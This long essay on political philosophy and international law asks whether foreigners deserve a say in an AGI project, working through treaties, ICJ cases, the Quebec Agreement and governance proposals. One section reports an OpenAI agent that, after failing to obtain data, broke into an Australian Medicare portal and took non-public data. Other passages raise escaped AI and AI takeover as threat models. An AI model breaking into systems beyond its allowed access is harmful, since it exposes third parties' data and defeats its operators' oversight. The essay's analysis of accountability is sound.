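The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy, so the articles wouldn't apply if American AGI put Bolivian exporters out of business. The harm has to come from the physical nature of the activity, "in response to a natural law", and not from a later policy decision. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that a government uses the weapons in a war, because that would take a decision.

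The explosion example is useful for thinking about AGI. If American officials used the system to attack Bolivia, other rules would apply, such as the ban on aggression. If the system escaped and released a deadly virus, the case would be more like the explosion, because no official would have chosen that result.

A lawyer for the project might reply that explosives follow the laws of chemistry, whereas an escaped AI system picks its own targets. That reply seems weak, because the limit was meant to exclude harm that depends on a policy decision, and an escaped system isn't carrying out anyone's policy. The lawyer would have a better case if the system only stole data from another country, since that can do serious harm without physical damage and so probably falls outside the articles. The Commission mainly had in mind things like refineries and reservoirs, and no court has applied the articles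 to AI.

An older rule may fit software better because it isn't limited to physical harm. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including an American, recommended a similar rule for computer networks, but only as a voluntary norm. The ICJ's rule covers only what a state knowingly allows, so a state may not be breaking it if its officials don't know that an AI agent has escaped.

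### The climate opinion

In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ unanimously confirmed that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and "cooperate in good faith" on climate change, according to UNRIC's *Climate*. The court rejected some governments' argument that the duty of prevention didn't fit climate change, which has countless sources and victims all over the world. This helps the farmer, who lives thousands of miles from the project and shares its danger with everyone else.

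The duty is also owed to the international community as a whole, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. Normally this means any state can complain of a breach, even one that hasn't injured it more than other states. Bolivia would need a rule of that kind, because an escaped system would threaten every country equally.

But the opinion is about the environment, and an escaped AI system isn't pollution. Bolivia could reply that the no-harm rule also protects people and property, and that the Corfu Channel case was about the deaths of sailors. This argument is reasonable, but the court has not yet considered it. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though governments and judges take them seriously.

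How the opinion came about may matter more for countries like Bolivia. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, led the campaign for the March 2023 General Assembly resolution that requested it. Vanuatu got an answer without a large market or much else to bargain with. Bolivia and its allies could seek a similar resolution about AI. The court's answer wouldn't stop the project, but the director would find it harder to claim that no rule applied to him.

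### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

In a secret agreement signed at Quebec on 19 August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave Britain the strongest form of say, a veto over American use of the bomb.

Britain won it through scientific knowledge, its wartime alliance with the United States and persistence. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade the Americans to build one. By early 1943 the American project was well ahead, and its officials had stopped sharing most information with Britain. Churchill spent months pressing Roosevelt to resume the exchange. He could offer more scientists, and he accepted an American veto over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

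Canada also contributed but got much less. It supplied uranium and hosted the conference, but Roosevelt kept its prime minister out of the discussions because he feared that other allies would demand seats. Canada received one place on the committee that supervised the joint work, but no right of consent.

Britain never used its veto to restrain the United States. On 4 July 1945, 12 days before the first test explosion, its representatives consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. The veto protected Britain's position as a partner but did nothing for the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

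After the war the Americans no longer needed British scientists. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped most sharing of atomic information, though few members knew about the Quebec Agreement. Leading senators learned of the British veto in 1947 and wanted it removed before they approved more of the European aid that Britain badly needed. On 7 January 1948, less than four and a half years after gaining the veto, Britain gave it up in return for limited technical cooperation and an end to the commercial restriction.

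In December 1950, after President Truman said publicly that he was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a right to be consulted. The official statement after their talks recorded only Truman's wish to keep him informed. After testing its own hydrogen bomb, Britain regained access to American nuclear technology in a 1958 agreement, but it did not regain its wartime veto.

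A foreign government bargaining over AGI should therefore get its rights in writing while the project still needs its help. It should also want them in a public treaty that legislators have approved, because Congress had no reason to respect a promise it didn't know about.

### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

The farmer's complaint about AGI is very similar to one that countries have made about nuclear war. Most countries that a nuclear war would endanger have never had any part in deciding whether to fight one. At three conferences in 2013 and 2014, in Norway, Mexico and Austria, many of them argued that nuclear war was a humanitarian problem as well as a military one. Fallout and failed harvests could kill people in countries that had nothing to do with the war, and no relief organisation could cope with the aftermath.

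On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing and using them. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. The nine nuclear-armed states took no part in the negotiations and have not joined. A treaty binds only its members, so the ban does not apply to them.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope that it will make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier bans did for landmines and cluster bombs. That may happen, but it is very hard to measure. The exposed states certainly gained a forum where they could set out their case together, though they couldn't make the nuclear powers answer it.

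The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and few countries have a stronger humanitarian complaint about nuclear weapons. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Six of them hadn't accepted the court's jurisdiction, so their cases never began. In 2016 the court dismissed the other three cases, against Britain, India and Pakistan, without considering the substance of the claims, because it found that the Marshall Islands had not had a legal dispute with those countries before suing.

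### The agent in the Medicare portal

Australians had no vote on how OpenAI should train its agents, but they got some answers after one agent broke into a government website. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It read parts of the portal's internal files and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

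OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and government staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The Australian government was at fault for some of the remaining delay, since the prime minister's office didn't hear until 19 September. The government told the public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice.

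A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), but sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical people, but admitted this was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

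This was a say of the third kind, a right to an answer, or close to it. Australians objected through their representatives, and a senior executive had to explain what the company had done. OpenAI now promises to notify victims immediately, even before it has all the facts. KBC reports that by the time of the hearing, the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI also said it would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

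On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). It also plans a dedicated regulator and has accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach, but hasn't released the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 23 November, after a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the government's response to the breach. Legislation is due in 2027.

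A statist could welcome this, because Australians got their answers through institutions they share with one another. But they had some advantages, because Australia is a rich country where OpenAI wants to do business, and its government can make that harder. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and it is surely not sending an executive to apologise to each of them in person.

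The process also depended on OpenAI reporting its own breach. A duty to give notice works badly if only the company knows there is anything to report, so outsiders need inspectors as well. The hearing also came after the harm. Nobody could hold one after an AI disaster that killed everyone, so for AGI the hearing has to come before the decision to build.

### Why statists can accept these rules

A statist can treat a say in AGI as Nagel treats trade, as something for governments to bargain over. If the United States promised Bolivia six months' notice, it would owe Bolivia that notice because of the promise, but it wouldn't owe Bolivia a share in decisions about the project. American citizens would keep their control, since their elected representatives would have made the promise and could withdraw it as the treaty allowed.

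This explains treaties well, but it is less convincing for customary law, which also binds states that never agreed to it. A state can sometimes exempt itself from a new customary rule by objecting from the start, so a statist might treat silence as consent. But silence is a very weak form of consent, and we wouldn't say the farmer had accepted the project just because she never wrote to Washington to complain.

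Some duties don't seem to depend on consent. In the Corfu Channel case, as the International Law Commission notes, the court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity". Albania owed British sailors a warning about mines in their path whether or not it had signed an agreement with Britain. A statist can easily accept this, because humane treatment would require it, but it means that a state may owe foreigners notice of a serious danger even if it hasn't agreed to give it. The statist can then argue that only the stronger forms of say, such as a veto, depend on a bargain.

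The Quebec Agreement should trouble a statist more than anything in the 2001 articles. Roosevelt gave Britain a veto over how Americans fought a war, without telling American voters or most of Congress. A leader's consent isn't the same as the people's. If statism is meant to protect citizens' control over their government, then that secret veto did far more damage than a public treaty giving Bolivia a right to comment would.

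Cosmopolitans will object that bargains favour the strong. Nagel could answer that it is unfortunate for the farmer that her government has so little to offer, but not necessarily unjust.

### What the three governments could obtain

The engineer, the data worker and the farmer face the same danger, but if foreigners get a say only by treaty, each will get only what their own government can negotiate. The Dutch engineer has the best prospects. The project needs Dutch chip-making machines, so her government could ask for test results before each large training run or for a place in a multinational project. Dutch leverage might last longer than Britain's did, because the machines need servicing and replacement for years.

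Her government might not want to use its leverage this way, though. In 2017 the Netherlands was the only country to vote against the nuclear ban treaty, because the treaty conflicted with its obligations to NATO. A government that relies on American military protection may decide that the alliance is worth more than a say over AGI. The engineer could vote against that choice, but most Dutch voters might approve of it.

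Kenya has less to bargain with, because contractors can move data labelling to another country. But its courts could help the data worker. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former content moderators for Facebook to sue its parent company, Meta, in Kenya. A similar case over his pay or working conditions might make some information about the project public, much as the Australian hearing did. It wouldn't give him a say in whether to build the system. To get him that say, Kenya would probably have to bargain together with other African governments.

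The Bolivian farmer's government supplies nothing the project needs and can't threaten to close a large market, but it could still use the methods of other exposed states. Bolivia already supported one such humanitarian campaign when it joined the nuclear ban treaty in 2019. It could also send the United States a documented request for information, modelled on the 2001 articles, and publish the reply or report that none came.

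Bolivia has already failed to compel another state to negotiate. In 2018 the ICJ ruled that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate over Bolivia's access to the sea, despite decades of talks and declarations about it. If the United States agreed to give notice about AGI, the farmer would still depend on officials in La Paz to tell her what they learned and to pass on her objections. The 2001 articles would require governments to inform her and ask her opinion, but no treaty has yet made that requirement binding for AI.

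## Judging again if the project gains power over other countries

The statists' tests depend on how the project relates to foreigners now. It doesn't govern the Bolivian farmer or act in her name, so she fails nearly all the tests. But if the project succeeds, it might end up governing her, and the same tests could then give a different result.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become the world's government in practice, even if nobody intended it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published the note as work in progress. This outcome is one of several the note considers. In others, rivals soon catch up, or the AI itself takes control.

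### From a technical lead to world rule

The argument can be divided into five steps, and each is open to doubt.

1. The developers build an AGI that does what they tell it to. If they fail, the system may take power for itself, and then no government rules anyone.
2. The project's governing board keeps the last word on what the system does, including where its written instructions are unclear. Forethought expects this by default, but the founders could instead write limits that the board can't change alone.
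3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon produces superintelligence. This is called an intelligence explosion. It would be slower if research had to wait for new chips, power stations or long experiments.
4. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it override all other states. It might automate over 99 percent of the economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls these examples speculative. Other states might act first, by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment until they got a copy of the system.
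5. The project's leaders keep the advantage. They could give it away, for instance by publishing the model, but they would be the ones to choose.

The fourth step depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose a rival is three months behind. The leader's system is then about 19 percent more powerful than the rival's if the power of the best AI systems doubles every year, and about 8,000 times more powerful if it doubles every week.

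Small disagreements about the steps also lead to very different conclusions. If each step has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a 3 percent chance, but at 80 percent per step it has a 33 percent chance. Nobody has good evidence for either set of numbers, so it would be a mistake to treat world rule as the expected result of building AGI, or to dismiss it.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. A government project has no higher authority that could do the same. A coalition of governments would face fewer rivals and could control the whole chip supply chain, so other states would find it even harder to stop. Sharing a project among several governments might therefore make world rule more likely, but rule by one person less likely.

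### The tests after the project has won

Suppose the project has succeeded. The United States has an automated army, it has disarmed Bolivia, and officials in Washington make rules that Bolivians must obey.

The all-subjected principle now entitles the farmer to a part in making those rules, because they bind her. Blake's test also gives her a claim, though how much she can claim depends on how much the officials regulate. If they only forbid Bolivia to build advanced AI, she is like the person the bouncer turns away, and can demand a justification for that one rule. If they also decide who owns her land and what taxes she pays, she has the same complaint as the tenant in Ohio.

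Sangiovanni's test is less reliable here because it depends on what people contribute. If machines could do nearly all the work and enforce the law, a government might need no contribution from the farmer or from the tenant in Ohio. His theory could then leave almost everyone without a claim when they most needed one.

For Nagel, the result depends on whether the officials claim to rule in Bolivians' name. He writes that a state asks for its members' active cooperation and can't legitimately have it without a justification, since otherwise its rule would be pure coercion. In "Nagel's Atlas", a reply to Nagel, the philosopher A. J. Julius objects, much as Abizadeh does, that someone who rules by force alone seems to escape the demand for justification. A project that conquered Bolivia and offered no excuse would then owe Bolivians less than one that claimed to govern for their good.

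Nagel's footnote on colonies and occupations gives a partial answer, because colonial rulers usually did claim to serve the people they ruled. They had practical reasons to do so, since they needed local clerks, tax collectors and soldiers, who are easier to recruit if they believe the government has some right to be there. A project with an automated army and civil service could do without these recruits, so it would have much less reason to claim any authority. Nagel's answer therefore works for most of the empires we know about but might fail for such a project.

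He could say instead that rule by bare force violates the basic right against coercion, which people have whether or not they share a state. This is a better answer, since it gives the farmer a very serious complaint, and the remedy is for the rule to end. But it doesn't give her an equal vote while the rule lasts, which could be a long time.

There is also a problem about when the farmer's claim would begin. Chris Bertram, commenting under Harry's *Nagel’s Atlas* (2005), a blog post about Julius's paper, finds "something silly" in how abruptly justice starts and stops applying under Nagel's theory. Full global justice would apply on the first morning of a world state and not at all the night before. With AGI, it might be impossible to say when justice began to apply, because the project could gain its advantage over months, and its leaders might not be sure they had it until they tried to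 use it.

According to Bertram, Julius thinks the demands of justice can instead grow gradually, as cooperation spreads beyond a state's borders. If claims also grew with a project's power over foreigners, the farmer would have a modest claim before she was fully a subject. Nagel doubts that justice comes in degrees, but his all-or-nothing view is much harder to apply when nobody can identify the day she became a subject.

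### A claim that comes too late

Even if everyone agreed on the date, the statist tests would give foreigners a claim to a say when they were least able to press it. Before the project succeeds, it needs Dutch machines and Kenyan labour and has reason to fear other states. Foreigners can bargain then, but the tests give them at most limited claims. Once the project has a decisive advantage, the tests give them a claim to take part in ruling the world, but the project no longer needs anything from them. Britain lost its atomic veto after the Americans stopped needing its scientists, even though it was still a valuable ally.

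The project could promise now to share power later, but the promise would be reliable only if someone could still enforce it after the project had gained power over other countries. Someone would have to build the means of enforcing it beforehand. Without them, an American president who made the promise would be relying on a later president to keep it when nobody could punish her for breaking it. The later president might have strong reasons to break it, such as an emergency or a sincere belief that she would govern the world better than a committee.

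### The argument from foreseeable subjection

This suggests an argument for giving foreigners a say before they become subjects:

1. People whom a government rules have a claim to a part in deciding how it rules them. (Statists accept this for citizens.)
2. If the project succeeds, it may come to rule foreigners.
3. Some decisions made before then will settle how it rules them, and nobody outside the project will be able to reverse them afterwards. Whom the system obeys is the clearest example.
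4. A claim to take part in a decision is worthless if other people may settle the matter just before the claim begins.
5. So foreigners have a claim to take part in those decisions now.

The fourth premise is easiest to accept when the change is certain. Suppose Congress writes a permanent constitution for an island in December and plans to annex the island in January. The islanders aren't American subjects in December, so by a strict statist test they have no claim to be heard until January, when the constitution is already in force. Most people would think Congress had cheated the islanders.

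A statist can reply that the islanders' case differs from the farmer's because the islanders' annexation has a date, while the farmer's subjection is only a possibility, and possibly being ruled is not the same as being ruled. For example, a law student may one day be the judge at your trial, but that doesn't give you a right to help mark her exams.

That is a good reply to a general principle that anyone who might gain power over us owes us a say. But if the student becomes a judge, other people will supervise her and you can appeal her decisions, so you lose nothing by waiting. The argument applies only to the few decisions where waiting would destroy the claim.

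The foreigners' claim could also be conditional. The project might give them no control over its present work but guarantee them a part in any government it came to exercise over them. If the project is unlikely to rule the world, Americans will probably never have to honor the guarantee. An official who expects Americans to give up a lot under the guarantee must also think that the project has a serious chance of ruling the world, so he can't refuse the guarantee on the ground that the danger is remote.

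Another objection is that many projects might lead to world rule. Several AI companies in the United States and China might, and a chip factory or a university laboratory might also turn out to be decisive. If each of them owed the farmer a say, she would be entitled to a say in much of the world's technology industry. Requiring a minimum probability of world rule before a project owes her a say doesn't solve this. Suppose ten projects each have a 3 percent chance of ruling the world, and at most one of them can. With a threshold of 10 percent, none of them would owe her a say, although she would have a 30 percent chance of being ruled by one of them.

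This objection shows that she should want one rule for all projects rather than a seat on each. Any developer whose system reached a stated level of ability would have to let outsiders approve the arrangements for controlling it. The rule would not apply to laboratories and factories until they had such a system.

The statist's best reply is that if the project might come to rule the farmer, she should ask it not to, instead of asking for a share in ruling everyone else. This seems right as far as it goes. Her first demand should be for safeguards that keep any project from ruling other countries. But whoever designs the safeguards must decide who can give the system orders, who can switch it off and who checks that neither power has changed hands. If only the project's own officials decide this, the farmer is relying on them to restrain themselves. The argument therefore supports giving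 outsiders a say over the safeguards, which is much less than a say over the whole project. Because it relies only on what people owe to those they rule, a statist can't reject it just because Bolivians and Americans don't yet share a state.

### Nagel's prediction that unjust power comes first

Nagel ends his article by speculating about how global justice might come about. He notes that in the history of states, power has usually come before legitimacy. First somebody concentrates power, and then the people under it demand that the ruler consider their interests and give them a voice. Founding the United States required the agreement of all thirteen former colonies, which would have been impossible without protecting slavery. Abraham Lincoln fought to preserve the Union because he thought progress towards justice depended on keeping one government over the whole territory.

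Nagel expects the same pattern internationally. He thinks the most likely path to some version of global justice is through effective but plainly unjust global institutions that today's most powerful states can tolerate. People could then fight over how those institutions use their power. He thinks states are much less likely to create a legitimate world authority first, just because justice requires one.

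This prediction doesn't give anyone permission to seize power, but someone might still use it to defend the project. If tyranny is often the first stage of democracy, perhaps the farmer should accept American rule now and press for the vote later. Cohen and Sabel resist the reasoning behind this defense because they think people who set up an authority over the whole world would already have to meet standards higher than humanitarian ones.

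AGI gives a further reason for doubt, because it could remove the pressures that led earlier rulers to reform. Nagel observes that the threat of revolution often made demands for reform credible. Kings gave way to parliaments partly because they needed taxes and soldiers, and the people who supplied them could refuse. A ruler with an automated economy and army would need neither, and his police could find the organisers of a revolt before it began, so unjust power might stay unjust.

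Writing in 2005, Nagel also says that conquest, which created so many states, is no longer an option on a large scale, so he expects global power to grow through other developments. A decisive strategic advantage could make conquest possible again, perhaps without a battle. So anyone who hopes to follow Nagel's path from power to justice has a strong reason to make sure that other people can still challenge the first global power. Two proposals for organising AGI development try to do this, and they give outsiders very different things.

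### A multinational project with weighted votes

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a project run by several governments. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built a global satellite network in the 1960s and 1970s. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to the chip supply chain.

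Members would invest money and receive equity, meaning a share of ownership and profits. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Other countries and companies could buy another 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. The remaining 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that haven't attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally between these countries and half by population.

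Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, what limits to place on its instructions and whether to release it to others. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The rule about founders would protect the other members better than the rule about votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the reserve carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 percentage points, or about 78 percent, which is enough to satisfy the rule about votes on its own. But six of the nine founders would still have to agree, so any four could block a major decision. MacAskill also wants leaders of every founding country to have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and he would divide the encrypted model between the founders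 so that no country could take it for itself.

These devices are a serious attempt to solve the timing problem, because they would constrain the United States even after the project succeeded, as long as they kept working. But the decision to train a more powerful system isn't on the list of major decisions. A separate safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the votes, might restrict it. If it didn't, the United States could decide alone to take the risk that worries the farmer most, and the others would have a say only when it was time to use the result.

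The whole arrangement is also temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that other countries gained power in Intelsat over time. They also had alternatives. The Soviet Union set up a rival network, and several countries launched their own satellites. If the AGI project has a monopoly, as MacAskill hopes, the smaller members will have no such alternative when talks on a permanent arrangement begin.

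MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but doubts that anything better is feasible. Forethought gives further reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a worldwide one, including that moving from a single ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. This has some force as an argument about the variety of moral views in government, but it is very weak as an argument about who has a claim to take part, because women had a claim to the vote even though including them only doubled the electorate.

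Forethought also cites a survey in 24 countries where 64 percent of respondents thought that the military or a strong leader could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent. This is a reason to worry about giving unlimited power to a world majority. But it may be a better reason to limit that power than to reserve it for countries where nearly a third of people gave the same answer.

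### Shares that foreigners can buy

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would leave AGI development to companies and let people in any country buy shares in them. Governments would still regulate the companies. The host government could stop work on a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. He presents this as an improvement on the present system and doesn't claim it is ideal.

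He argues that property law is older and better tested than any new international body. Foreign governments and rich foreigners would own part of the leading project, so they might be less inclined to race against or sabotage it. The company and the government would also divide power between them. This could all make the farmer safer without giving her any part in the decision.

Bostrom points out that an American government project would exclude the 95.8 percent of humanity who don't live in the United States. He compares this with his own plan using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. A national project in which all Americans had equal control would score about 0.96. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares scores about 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

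The comparison is fair but limited, and it is of little use to the farmer, who has no control in the first case and probably no shares in the second. The figures also depend on each share carrying the same control, whereas Bostrom suggests several classes of shares. In his illustration, ordinary shares that anyone could buy have one vote each, and some founders' shares have 1,000. If only 1 percent of the shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, holders of the founders' shares would have 91 percent of the votes, so foreigners could own most of the company but have almost no control over it.

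Even with one vote per share, a say would be expensive. If the company were worth $5 trillion, a person would need about $610 of shares to have the same fraction of the vote as in a world election. The Kenyan data worker, who earns $2 an hour, would have to spend everything he earned in 305 hours. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, pension funds, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for these people and let them vote on how to use the shares.

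The bigger difficulty is that shareholders get votes according to how much money they have invested, not how much danger they face. A rich investor in Geneva and the farmer would die in the same disaster, but only the investor would have a vote. He would also collect the profits if all went well, so he might reasonably accept a risk that she would refuse.

### What the engineer, the data worker and the farmer would get

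| | Multinational project | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch engineer | Her government has a vote and, with three other founders, can block major decisions | She can buy shares, or her pension fund can buy them for her |
| Kenyan data worker | Money and assurances for Kenya, and a vote only if Kenya buys equity | A very small vote if he or a fund can afford shares |
| Bolivian farmer | Money and assurances for Bolivia, and a vote only if Bolivia buys equity | In practice, a vote only if an organisation buys shares for her |

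Both proposals give the engineer some say, though the multinational project gives her government far more power than she could buy with her savings. The United States needs her country more than it needs the other two people's countries.

Kenya and Bolivia could buy a stake in the multinational project, but a country would need to provide more than 1 percent of the investment to get a board seat. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. One percent of that is $10 billion, roughly 8 percent of Kenya's annual output and nearly a fifth of Bolivia's.

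If Bolivia stayed out of the project but remained in good standing, and every other country did too, Bolivia would own about 0.033 percent of it. Out of $1 trillion in profits, Bolivians would get about $28 each and Americans more than $1,500. Bolivia could also buy access to the project's AI, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. But Bolivia would hold no switch and no part of the model. The founders could restrain one another, but the farmer would have to hope they never agreed to break their promise to her country.

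A fairly small change would give the farmer's government more than a promise. Countries in good standing could vote with the 10 percent that MacAskill already reserves for them, even if they hadn't joined. The United States and the eight other founders hold 67 percent, just over the two-thirds they need for a major decision. If all the shares sold to newcomers also carried votes, and the threshold were 70 percent, the founders would need some outside support. They could still get it from richer countries that had bought equity, so her government would gain some influence but no veto.
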